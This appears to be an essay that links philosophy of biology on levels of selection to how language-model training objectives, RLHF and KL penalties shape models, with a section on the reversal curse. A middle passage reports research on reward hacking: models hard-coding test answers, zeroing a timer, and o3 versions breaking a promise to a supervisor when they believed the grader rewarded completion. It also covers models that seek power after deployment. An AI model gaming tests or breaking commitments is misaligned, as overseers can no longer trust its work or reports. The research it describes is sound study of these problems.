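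The causal graph for sickle-cell anaemia resembles the one for the bicycle race. Arrows run from both alleles to the mixture of haemoglobin in the child's red blood cells, from there to the child's survival, and from survival to the number of copies each allele leaves. If doctors saved every child who caught malaria, S would lose its advantage when paired with A. The graph for the mouse t-allele needs another arrow, which runs from the allele to its share of the male's sperm without passing through his survival or health.

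The genotype description of sickle-cell anaemia seems natural to so many people partly because the effects of the two alleles combine in the child before either allele is passed on. But S is still a cause in this graph, and Waters could accept every arrow in it. The graph would be wrong only if S helped its own copies without helping those of the A in the same child, and no defender of the gene's-eye view has claimed that. The graph also has no arrow that marks where the selected thing ends and its environment begins.

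Causal graphs are more decisive when two methods of analysis imply different causes. *Independence and the Levels of Selection* (Bourrat 2024) discusses an example from Sober in which every group consists of animals of the same height, and each animal's fitness depends only on its own height. Tall groups then do better than short ones. The multilevel Price equation, which divides evolutionary change into a part between groups and a part within them, assigns all the change to selection between groups. Contextual analysis estimates the effects of an animal's own height and its group's average height, each with the other held fixed, and correctly finds no effect of the group.

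Contextual analysis can separate the effect of an animal's own height from the effect of its group's average height only if height varies within groups. If every animal is exactly as tall as its group's average, no statistical method can separate the two effects from observations alone. An experimenter could separate them by moving a tall animal into a short group and seeing whether it still did well.

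Thies and Watson (2019) trace such disagreements to the two methods' causal models, which are not equivalent. Biologists therefore cannot tell which method is right just by running both calculations on the data. They must already know something about how individuals and groups affect fitness.

In *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*, Krupp (2024) goes further and argues that every trait has a proper level of selection, the one that is "causally apt". He thinks knowledge of causes should determine both the level and the statistical method. One of his examples is a thermostat, which responds only to the temperature at its sensor, although latitude and air pressure can affect the temperature of the room. If someone warmed the sensor in a cold room, the air conditioning would come on. Krupp thinks adaptations are similarly responses to their direct causes, and that describing only the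 genes at the beginning and the fitness at the end leaves out what shaped them.

An altruistic animal lowers its own fitness to help others, and a spiteful animal lowers its own fitness to harm them. In a population of fixed size, however, a gene that raises the fitness of some animals must lower the fitness of others, so some biologists have argued that altruism and spite could be two names for the same thing. Krupp objects that adaptations for feeding relatives are very different from adaptations for poisoning strangers. An intervention would show the difference, because taking away the food an animal brings to its relatives would stop the help but would not stop another animal from poisoning strangers.

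This is a good argument against ignoring everything between genes and fitness, but it is less effective against context-specific descriptions. Waters's two descriptions of sickle-cell anaemia include the same direct causes, so knowing those causes does not show that only one is at the proper level.

### Wilson's entwined levels

The philosopher Robert Wilson (2003), in *Pluralism, Entwinement, and the Levels of Selection*, rejected both the search for a proper level of selection in every case and the usual argument for pluralism. He pointed out that the same mathematics can describe very different things, as when game theory is applied to people, organisations and insect societies. A shared equation is therefore not enough to show that two models describe the same process.

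Wilson accepted that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith had shown a much closer match than this between their two descriptions. But he objected that they measured a group's success only by the number and types of individuals it produces. Suppose that a nest of ten insects leaves thirty descendants, either in three nests of ten or in one nest of thirty. The group output, π, is the same in both cases, and so are the numbers for each type of insect. But if a nest of thirty runs out of food, the two lineages will fare differently in the next generation. An experimenter who split the large nest into three could change that outcome without changing any of the four fitness parameters for the generation that produced the nest.

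The objection limits what these parameters can represent, but it does not refute the translation between them. In Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's model, groups dissolve every generation, so there are no lineages of groups to follow. This assumption holds for pairs of alleles but not for many insect nests.

Wilson proposed that levels of selection are often "entwined", meaning that certain properties or processes reliably occur together but make no separate contributions to fitness. He imagined insects whose nests have holes that let in intruders. Large insects can block the holes with their bodies, but they also eat more, so a nest does best with a certain proportion of them. Safe nests can spare more insects to look for food, and the extra food allows some insects to grow large.

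In these nests, selection favours large insects and insects that block holes, which are the same insects. It also favours nests that are hard to invade, and those are the nests with the right proportion of large insects. Wilson thought that selection among insects and selection among nests were intertwined too, in which case it would make no sense to ask how much each contributed to the outcome. Experimenters could separate the two levels only by altering the relationships between them.

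Wilson applied the idea to experiments on flour beetles that the biologist Michael Wade began in the 1970s. Wade selected whole groups of beetles with high rates of population growth and compared them with random controls and with lines in which he allowed only individual selection. Under some conditions, group selection had a large effect, larger than that of individual selection. Wilson did not dispute this. But a group's growth depends partly on how often its beetles eat one another, so in his view selecting fast-growing groups also selects a tendency in individual beetles, and the experiments do not show that selection acts on the group property alone.

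The marbles in Sober's toy give some reason to doubt this reasoning. Greenness and small size also occur together there, but painting the marbles would separate the two. An experimenter could similarly plug the holes of a nest with wax. If this made the nest as safe as large insects do, it would show that size protects nests by blocking holes. For the beetles, an experimenter could remove eggs by hand, which would imitate the effect of cannibalism on growth without changing any beetle's behaviour.

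The wax does change the natural relationship between size and safety, as Wilson could point out. That makes the test informative, just as painting marbles is informative because it breaks the natural relationship between colour and size. Wilson accepts that being hard to invade and having the right proportion of large insects are not identical, and that one could exist without the other, so his examples are unlike diameter and circumference, which nobody can separate even in principle.

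His argument is stronger when he denies that each level must have a definite share of causal responsibility. In an AS child, whose fitness is 1, replacing S with A lowers fitness by 0.1, and replacing A with S lowers it by 0.8. These losses have definite causes, but they do not divide the child's fitness into a part due to S and a part due to A. An intervention can show how much difference an allele makes given its partner, even when no definite share of the fitness is due to that allele.

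### Parts, wholes and overlapping definitions

Intervention tests fail when one variable includes another by definition. Suppose a causal graph contains S-beside-A and the AS genotype as separate variables. Testing the allele would require adding or removing S beside A while holding the genotype fixed, which is impossible. It is also impossible to change the genotype while holding the allele and its partner fixed. If we counted each impossible test as evidence against a cause, we would have to conclude that neither the allele nor the genotype affects survival.

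Woodward later introduced a condition, "independent fixability", that rules out using such graphs to test for separate causes. Variables meet it if an intervention could set them to any combination of their values. S-beside-A and AS do not meet it, so they belong in different descriptions rather than in one graph as rivals. This supports Waters's claim that no experiment can decide between the two descriptions, but it is not evidence that they are equally useful.

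Wholes and parts raise a similar problem. Bourrat assumes that a group can't change unless something about its members changes. Okasha had argued that selection among groups can nevertheless be independent of selection among their members, because a group's fitness must depend on some properties of its members but not necessarily on their fitness. Bourrat replies that this independence fails in the long run if groups have a maximum size. Altruists can't take over the population while groups of altruists die out, because more altruists will need more groups to live in.

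He then considers a weaker kind of independence, in which someone could change the strength of selection at one level without changing it at the other. In his example, one group contains individuals with trait values of 1 and 2, and another has individuals with values of 2 and 3. Each individual leaves as many offspring as its trait value. The strength of selection is the slope of a line relating relative reproduction (an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average of 2) to the trait. This slope is 0.5 within each group and 0.5 between the groups' averages.

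Bourrat then changes one trait value in the second group from 2 to 1, without changing that individual's two offspring. The slope within its group falls to 0.25, and the slope between groups rises from 0.5 to 1 because the second group's average trait value falls from 2.5 to 2. The multilevel Price equation therefore fails the test, and so does contextual analysis. In a case where an individual's own trait and its group's average matter equally, the same change moves the strengths of their effects from 0.25 each to 0.15 and 0.85.

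Bourrat's solution is to divide each trait value into the part an individual would have alone and the part that comes from living with others. Woodlice, for instance, resist drying out better when they gather in groups. An experimenter might change how well one woodlouse resists drying on its own without changing how much it gains from company. In his numerical example, such a change reduces the strength of individual selection from 0.6 to 0.3 and leaves that of group selection at 1.

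The test has limits, some of which Bourrat points out. It differs from Woodward's test for causation because it changes an individual's trait while keeping its offspring fixed. This is like making a moth paler and arranging for birds to eat it no more often than before, which changes the statistical relationship between colour and survival but does not show whether colour affects survival.

Bourrat's method also fails his own test when he divides up the number of offspring instead of the trait. If one individual has an extra offspring, the strength of individual selection rises from 0.375 to 0.556, while the strength of group selection falls from 0.125 to 0.111. This fall comes entirely from dividing by the population average, which rises from 2 to 2.25. The slope for the group's contribution, measured in actual offspring, stays at 0.25. So whether two strengths of selection are independent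 can depend on the scale of measurement as well as on the biology.

The method would be hard to extend to pairs of alleles. A biologist can take a woodlouse out of its group and see how it does alone, but cannot test an S allele outside a body. The nearest case is a person who has one S allele and a partner allele that produces no working haemoglobin. Such people usually have a form of sickle-cell disease. If their condition counts as the effect of S alone, the benefit of S beside A comes entirely from the combination. If the missing haemoglobin counts instead as another environment for S, this case also shows only how S does in a particular context.

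## What a training objective does in the making of a language model

People often describe large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as "just next-token predictors". A token is a word or a piece of a word, and engineers begin by training an LLM to predict the next token in existing text. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare this description with the gene's-eye view of evolution. They suspect that both views appeal to people because explaining how a thing is built seems to explain everything about it.

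One thought experiment involves two systems, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The first answers questions about the no-hitters of the 1970s well but does badly when asked how to whisk an egg. Both systems predict next tokens, so next-token prediction alone can't explain why they differ.

Something that two systems share can't explain how they differ, but it may still be a cause of what each of them does. Oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down and its neighbour didn't, yet neither would burn without it. To find out what kind of cause a training objective is, we have to look at how training works.

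### How a loss changes the weights

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives "apple" as an example of a single token, and "un", "believ" and "able" as three tokens that make up one word. Developers fix the list of tokens before training begins. Given some text, the model calculates a score, or logit, for every token on the list and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The scores depend on the text and on the model's weights, often billions of adjustable numbers.

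A loss function measures how wrong a model's predictions are, as Stanford HAI's *What is a Loss Function?* explains. The usual loss for an LLM is cross-entropy. For a single prediction, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 nats, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.01 gives 4.605.

Suppose that in the training text "salt and" continues with "pepper" 70% of the time and with "vinegar" the other 30%, and that the model gives each a probability of 0.5. With only two possible tokens, a single logit z is enough, and the probability of "pepper" is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the next token is "pepper", the slope of the loss with respect to z is p − 1, or −0.5. If it is "vinegar", the slope is p, or +0.5. The average over ten typical examples is

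(7 × −0.5 + 3 × 0.5)/10 = −0.2.

The negative sign means raising z would lower the average loss, so gradient descent raises z by a small step proportional to the slope. A step of 0.2 raises p from 0.5 to 0.55 and lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.658.

In a real model, the logits come from a long calculation that involves all the weights. The training program works backwards through that calculation to find the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The program averages the gradient over a batch of examples, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with another batch.

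Training on "salt and" settles at p = 0.7, where each "pepper" example has a slope of −0.3 and each "vinegar" example a slope of +0.7, so seven "pepper" examples cancel three "vinegar" examples. The examples still push z in opposite directions, just as malaria and anaemia still kill children when the two genes are equally fit. A batch of ten with eight "pepper" examples will move z, so p wanders around 0.7, much as allele frequencies drift in a small population.

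The balance also depends on how much of the context the model uses. If "vinegar" nearly always follows a mention of chips, a model that uses the earlier words can give "vinegar" a high probability there and a low one elsewhere. The 0.7 was an average over contexts, like the averaged fitness of S.

### Rewards and changes of function

Most chatbots go through further training. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026), developers first fine-tune the model on selected pairs of instructions and responses, then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This fine-tuning usually keeps the cross-entropy loss but changes the text, while reinforcement learning changes the objective. The model generates a reply, a scoring procedure gives it a number called a reward, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. In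 RLHF, the reward comes from a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer. For programming tasks, the reward can come from running the code and counting the tests it passes.

Lin stresses that these later stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter to an unchanged predictor. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the company builds a product around them with standing instructions, search tools and a rule for picking tokens based on their probabilities.

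Grzankowski and colleagues use this history to argue that a thing gains a new function when it is both used in a new way and redesigned for that use, but not through use alone. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner. After children began to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and although many people use it as a lubricant, there is little evidence that the company has altered the basic formula for that purpose. On this account, LLMs resemble Play-Doh because developers have retrained them to answer questions and give advice.

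If functions come from design history, the argument works for any model that has had such retraining. On this view, a model fresh from pretraining is only a next-token predictor, even if it can already translate French. Function in this sense is what designers shaped a thing to do, and it doesn't settle what goes on inside.

### Three claims in one slogan

Someone who calls an LLM "just a next-token predictor" may be claiming any of these things:

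- The next-token loss shaped the model's weights.
- The model's output is a set of probabilities for the next token.
- The model computes nothing else, or aims at nothing else.

The claim about weights is true of pretraining but incomplete for a model that has also been trained with reinforcement learning. The claim about output is true of ordinary LLMs, however they were later trained. Grzankowski and colleagues quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who wrote of next-token prediction that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". But neither claim implies that next-token prediction is all the model computes or aims at.

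The claim about output also allows us to describe the model as assigning probabilities to entire texts. If a model gives the first token of a two-token reply a probability of 0.5, and the second token a probability of 0.2 given the first, the whole reply has a probability of 0.1. The losses for the two tokens, 0.693 and 1.609, add up to 2.303, the loss for a probability of 0.1. The same calculation works for longer texts. One can therefore convert a description in terms of tokens in context into one in terms of entire texts, and back, as Kerr and Godfrey-Smith did with the fitnesses of particles and groups.

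Grzankowski and colleagues nearly make this point when they discuss attention heads, the parts of an LLM that draw on earlier tokens. They write that a system that predicted each token from the previous one alone would be bad at answering questions, and might really be a mere next-token predictor. They conclude that LLMs also map networks of associations among tokens. Someone who likes the slogan could fairly answer that these associations are how the prediction works. But they would then have to drop the word "just", because the prediction would depend on whatever the model has learned about grammar, baseball or eggs.

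In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a case where the task is to predict one token. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. They found that the model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a twisting curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the line's width by an operation like rotating the curve. The loss depends only on the probability given to the line break, so a person who knew only the objective could not have predicted the curve.

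Alexander argues that the slogan confuses levels of optimization. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum thinks about numbers, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Alexander admits that the comparison is slightly off, because AI companies are a closer match for evolution. Next-token prediction is more like the brain's learning process, which, on one theory, works by predicting sensations.

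The argument shows that we can't infer what something thinks about from how it was trained, but it doesn't establish that LLMs think. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff put the burden on people who call LLMs "just" predictors, complaining that they rarely specify which capacity the models are supposed to lack.

### Objectives that differ only on paper

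Part of any description of training is a matter of convention. Cross-entropy is one way to score the "salt and" predictions. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082 nats.

The cross-entropy is 0.693 nats. The difference, 0.611, is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next token is to someone who knows only the true frequencies. It doesn't depend on the model, so its slope with respect to every weight is zero. Both objectives therefore give the same slope on z, −0.2, and they produce the same model if the starting weights, batches and steps are the same. No one could tell from the training whether a developer meant to minimize surprise or match the data, though these sound like different aims.

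Other changes make a difference, such as scoring a prediction by its error or by the square of its error. The error is one minus the probability the model assigned to the right token.

| Objective | Average at p = 0.5 | Slope on z at p = 0.5 | Slope on z at p = 0.7 | Where p settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.693 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| KL divergence | 0.082 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Squared error | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
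| Plain error | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.084 | Towards 1 |

A model trained on plain error would become ever more certain of "pepper", although "vinegar" follows nearly a third of the time. Squared error has the same best answer as cross-entropy but approaches it differently. When the model gives "pepper" a probability of 0.01, the slope is −0.69 for cross-entropy and about −0.014 for squared error, so a model that badly underrates a token would correct itself about fifty times more slowly under squared error. Because each weight affects many predictions, this difference in training can also lead to different final weights.

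Replacing the objective with one that has different gradients is therefore an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it changes the model. Replacing cross-entropy with KL divergence changes only the number on the developer's screen. (Measuring loss in bits instead of nats falls in between. It multiplies every slope by 1.44, which a developer can undo by taking smaller steps.)

### Reward maximization as Bayesian updating

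Reinforcement learning provides a less obvious pair of equivalent descriptions. If developers trained an LLM only to maximize reward, the best possible result would be a model that always produced the single highest-scoring text. To prevent this, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse this objective:

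J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The highest value of J belongs to the model

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward for text x and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a belief in the light of evidence. The original model supplies the prior probabilities and the reward plays the part of the evidence.

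Suppose a model gives polite replies 20% of the time and rude ones 80%. Polite replies earn a reward of 1 and rude ones 0, and β is 0.5. Each polite reply then gets a weight of e², about 7.39, and each rude reply gets a weight of 1. Z is 0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 = 2.28, so the share of polite replies rises to 1.48/2.28, or 65%. A weaker penalty would allow a larger share. Someone who gave a hypothesis a 20% probability, and then saw evidence 7.39 times as likely if it were true as if it were false, should also end at 65%.

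*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof that the two descriptions agree. J equals β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*), and the first term does not depend on the model being trained. Maximizing penalized reward is therefore equivalent to minimizing the distance from the Bayesian answer, for the same reason that minimizing cross-entropy is equivalent to minimizing KL divergence.

Korbak and colleagues prefer the Bayesian description to the reinforcement learning one. Reward maximization without the penalty ruins a model's variety, they note, while other methods that minimize a divergence work well and are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They infer that the divergence accounts for the method's success, and that calling it reinforcement learning is only a redescription. The penalty does matter, since removing it changes the result. But the reward matters too, because if every text earned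 the same reward, the best model would be the original one. Their argument supports using the Bayesian description to design new methods more than it shows that the reinforcement learning description gets the causes wrong.

The equivalence also has limits in practice. It concerns the best possible model, which training only approaches as it converges. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes this and adds that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping early. Developers can also leave the penalty out by setting β to 0. The formula for π* would then require dividing by zero, so the Bayesian description no longer applies. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* compares runs with β at 0 and at 0.02, which produced models that behaved differently.

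A description of the target also does not specify how a system reaches it. Korbak and colleagues mention that one can approximate such a target by filtering a model's output. In the example, a program that passed on every polite reply and a random 13.5% of the rude ones would also give users 65% polite replies, without changing any of the model's weights.

### Whether a model trained on reward aims at reward

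In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is a signal the training program uses to change the network, and that many people misunderstood this. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens the computations that led it to do so, such as those for recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. None of these computations needs to represent reward, so the trained system need not have reward as its goal, even though textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize reward. Turner predicted that such training would not usually produce a system that reliably chose reward over finishing the task when it could have only one.

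Turner thought that selecting for high reward in training need not produce systems that pursue reward. By the same reasoning, he argued, evolution's selection for reproductive success should have produced people who care about nothing else, and it did not. He added that selection for reward is equally selection for whatever always accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then a robot that seeks red objects does just as well.

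In Sober's terms, training selects *for* behaviour that earns reward, because the reward determines the update. There is only selection *of* the motive behind that behaviour, as there was of the green marbles. If two motives always produce the same actions during training, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either one.

The writer Gwern objected, in the forum thread *When is reward ever the optimization target*, that a training algorithm with no representation of reward may still produce a network that pursues it. He gave the example of two networks, which the same algorithm can produce, playing a machine with two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right one. A network with memory, which receives a record of its past rewards, may pull the left lever about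 five times after the move and then switch, even though its weights are frozen.

Gwern's example refutes any claim that such algorithms can't produce reward-tracking systems. But it doesn't quite test what Turner meant, because pulling the rewarded lever is the whole task, so the network never has to choose between completing a task and getting the reward. Others in the thread mentioned AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches for the moves with the highest predicted reward. AlphaZero targets reward by design, but Turner had limited his argument to methods without such planning.

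Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a language model can score highly by doing something unintended. Every model they tested did so at a noticeable rate in most of the settings, and reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate. Turner responded to such findings in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He argued that a model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test is exploiting a badly specified task and need not care about the reward signal itself. He cited an experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

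A commenter on that essay doubted that the distinction is so clear, and cited a model that was told to speed up a program and overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had assumed that a system would have no thoughts about reward early in training, so there would be none to strengthen, but an LLM's pretraining data includes text about reward. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it by itself.

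Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this by changing what a model believed about its grader, the process that scores its output. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and was given a task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

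| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In similar tests on coding style, the models followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers more often as training went on. OpenAI also found that, over the course of such training, o3's written reasoning referred more often to how tasks are graded or rewarded.

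In the late version, beliefs about reward were among the causes of what the model did, which is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than shape a model from outside. The test does not show that reward was the model's final goal, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. Turner's prediction about final goals therefore remains open, but his argument is not a reason to expect models to ignore reward.

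### Where the comparison with genes breaks down

Sober and Lewontin argued that Williams mistook the result of a calculation for a cause. A gradient is both, so their objection does not apply to it. Malaria kills children whether or not anyone calculates that the averaged fitness of S is 0.96. In training, the program calculates that the slope on z is −0.2 and changes z because of that result. A developer can find the loss in the code, change it and get a different model.

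But some of the quantities in a description of training are closer to bookkeeping. Plain gradient descent uses only slopes, so deleting the loss of 0.693 from the records would not change the weights. Nobody can calculate the KL divergence from the true frequencies of ordinary text, because nobody knows those frequencies. Each training step responds to one batch and does not minimize the average loss over all the training text, so "the model minimizes its loss" is a summary of a very large number of steps.

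Another difference is that selection sorts individuals that already vary, whereas gradient descent repeatedly alters one model. Grzankowski and colleagues try to connect the two processes through a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries responses at random and gives more weight to those that succeed. If we treat the weights as the proportions of different types in a population, and the rewards as their fitnesses, learning looks like natural selection.

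The formula for π* has exactly the same form as the rule for how selection changes allele frequencies. A reply's new probability is its old probability times a factor that depends on its reward, divided by the average of that factor. For an allele, the factor is its averaged fitness. Polite replies go from 20% to 65%, as an allele would in one generation if its averaged fitness were 7.39 times its rival's. But replies leave no offspring, and the formula gives only the end point of training. During training, every step changes weights that many replies share, so making one kind of reply more probable can alter unrelated ones, a link with no counterpart among alleles in a population.

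The likeness also fits pretraining poorly, even though the slogan is about pretraining. The text already contains the correct next token, and the program adjusts the probabilities of all the tokens at once, so the model doesn't try a token and wait for a reward.

The pretraining loss scores each token separately, so a sentence does not succeed or fail as a unit. This makes the sentence a weak counterpart to Hull's interactor, a concept Grzankowski and colleagues use to distinguish tokens from the larger structures they form. A whole reply is a better counterpart in simple reinforcement learning, where it receives the reward and every token in it shares the credit. If a reply reaches the right answer despite a mistaken step, training makes that step more probable too, much as an allele can spread because of the other genes it occurs with.

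One can also look for a population inside the model. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats training as selection among "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence what the model does. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A model might pass its tests because it seeks reward, because it wants to reach deployment and gain power there, or because it has a collection of habits that happen to score well. If all of these produce the same behaviour in training, selection by score can't favour one over another. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) emphasizes that they could still lead to radically different behaviour after training.

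Like alleles, patterns share a body, and each one's success depends partly on the others. But patterns are much harder to count because they have no fixed boundaries and no copies. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest measuring a pattern's influence by removing it and seeing how much the model's probabilities change, but they offer this only as an illustration. They also acknowledge that the order of events may matter. If a model gets caught cheating a few times early in training, it may never try a subtler cheat that would have earned more reward. Developers also test a model before release and change its training if they dislike the results, so the reward written into the program only partly determines which patterns last.

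## Experiments that vary the objective, the data or the optimizer

Suppose someone edits the "salt and" training text so that "pepper" follows 40% of the time instead of 70%. The same program then produces a model that settles at a probability of 0.4 for "pepper" instead of 0.7. The edit didn't change the formula, which is cross-entropy, but it did change the loss, because the formula and the data together determine a given network's loss at every setting of its weights. The edit therefore changed the objective only if "objective" means the formula with its data, rather than the formula alone.

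How the objective is defined affects how to test a claim such as "the model does this because it is a next-token predictor". If the objective is only the formula, an experimenter has to change the formula and keep the data fixed. If the objective also includes the data, changing either one changes the objective.

### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model can learn a fact in one direction and be unable to recall it in the other. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When the sentences put the description first, as this one does, the largest version gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time but the right description for a name 0.1% of the time. When the sentences put the name first, the model failed in the opposite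 direction. Given a description, it assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models could reverse a fact when it appeared in the prompt, so the problem was in recalling it from the weights.

Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but no training step raises the probability of A after B. In probability theory, Bayes' rule links the two. Suppose a text mentions 100 people equally often, each with a unique description, and a model gives every name a probability of 1% and always follows it with the right description. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the right name given its description is 0.01/0.01, or 1. But a network does not apply Bayes' rule to its own predictions; it calculates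 the probability of a name after a description separately, and can get it wrong.

In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) therefore changed the order in which models make predictions. They trained small models on pairs of made-up keys and values, then asked for the value given the key and the key given the value.

| Training method | Key to value | Value to key |
|---|---|---|
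| Left to right | 100% | 0% |
| Left to right, on the text and its token-by-token reversal | 100% | 0% |
| Filling in hidden tokens, with a fixed share hidden | 21% | 22% |
| Filling in hidden tokens, with a random share hidden | 100% | 100% |

Token-by-token reversal fails because it also scrambles every key longer than one token. Kitouni and colleagues mostly used a different network design for each method, but found consistent results when they used one design for all. The change of formula therefore caused the difference in results on this task.

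The benefit was smaller on realistic text. After training on Wikipedia passages, a model that filled in hidden tokens answered 7.9% of backward questions correctly, compared with 4.3% for a left-to-right model of the same size. The left-to-right model did better on forward questions, answering 14% correctly compared with 11%.

LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion weights, applies the same idea on a larger scale. It starts with a fully hidden reply and fills it in over several rounds. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, gave it lines from famous Chinese poems and asked for the next line or the previous one. LLaDA got 51.8% of the next lines and 45.6% of the previous ones right, while GPT-4o got 82.7% and 34.3%.

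This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because GPT-4o also differs from LLaDA in its data, size and later training. Nie and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison between one-billion-parameter models that shared their data and design but differed in whether they predicted from left to right. The two kinds performed about equally well across six tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the choice of objective seems to have mattered little for most of what those tests measure.

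### Changing the data or the network instead

Changing the data can also greatly reduce the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept the next-token objective but trained on each text both forwards and backwards, leaving names and certain other phrases intact in the reversed version. Their models did far better than ordinary ones at recalling facts in reverse.

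Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, narrowed down what the training has to contain. One of their methods trains the model to fill in hidden tokens. Another keeps next-token prediction but precedes each full fact with a copy in which A is hidden, so the model has to predict A after seeing B. They then repeated the training without ever hiding A.

| Facts about | Filling in hidden tokens | Next-token prediction after a partly hidden copy | Either method if A is never hidden |
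|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-token training scored close to 0% on all three. Both objectives succeeded only with training examples in which the model had to work out A from B, so the next-token objective can succeed and the hidden-token objective can fail. Next-token prediction therefore causes the reversal curse on ordinary text, but not through the objective alone. The claim that the objective and the data together cause it is better supported, since no method in this experiment worked without such examples.

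The fix may also be more superficial than it appears. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the models' internal states for a fact and for its reverse were about as far apart as the states for different facts. The models seem to have stored each direction as a separate entry.

The formula and its data explain only part of the result. Hiding A in "A is B" trains a model to recover A when B is on its right, but the reverse question puts B on the left. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, asked why the skill should carry over. In their one-layer model, the support that B gives to A is the strength of the stored link from B to A multiplied by the attention from the hidden position to B. Training in one direction strengthens the link, but whether this helps in the other direction depends on how the network represents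 position.

Jeon and colleagues used pairs of letters, such as d and D, in sequences of ten symbols. The lowercase letter always came first in training, and the models had to recover it from the uppercase one. The researchers kept the formula and the training sequences the same and changed only the way the network encodes position.

| Encoding of position | Trained order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
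| Added to each token's content | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Rotation that depends on relative distance (RoPE) | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Adjustment to attention for distance (ALiBi) | 99.7% | 99.8% |

In the first design, the stored link depends on B's position, so it is of little use when B moves. The objective, on either reading, cannot explain why one of these models fails and another succeeds. It still matters, since a left-to-right model with one layer scored 0% in the reversed order.

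Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, also attribute the curse to the network. They think transformers, the networks behind most LLMs, represent the same concept inconsistently in different roles, so a model can't use what it learned about a person as the subject of a sentence when that person is the answer. They overcame the curse without reversed text by using a design that predicts internal representations. This design changes both what the model predicts and how the network works, so the result does not isolate the network as the cause.

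### Finding a path

Planning tasks show a different way for next-token training to fail. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) used a map in which several separate paths lead out from one starting point. A model receives the start, a goal and a shuffled list of the links, and has to write out the path from start to goal. For example, if one path runs 4–2–6–7 and another runs 4–3–5–1, the answer for goal 7 is 4, 2, 6, 7.

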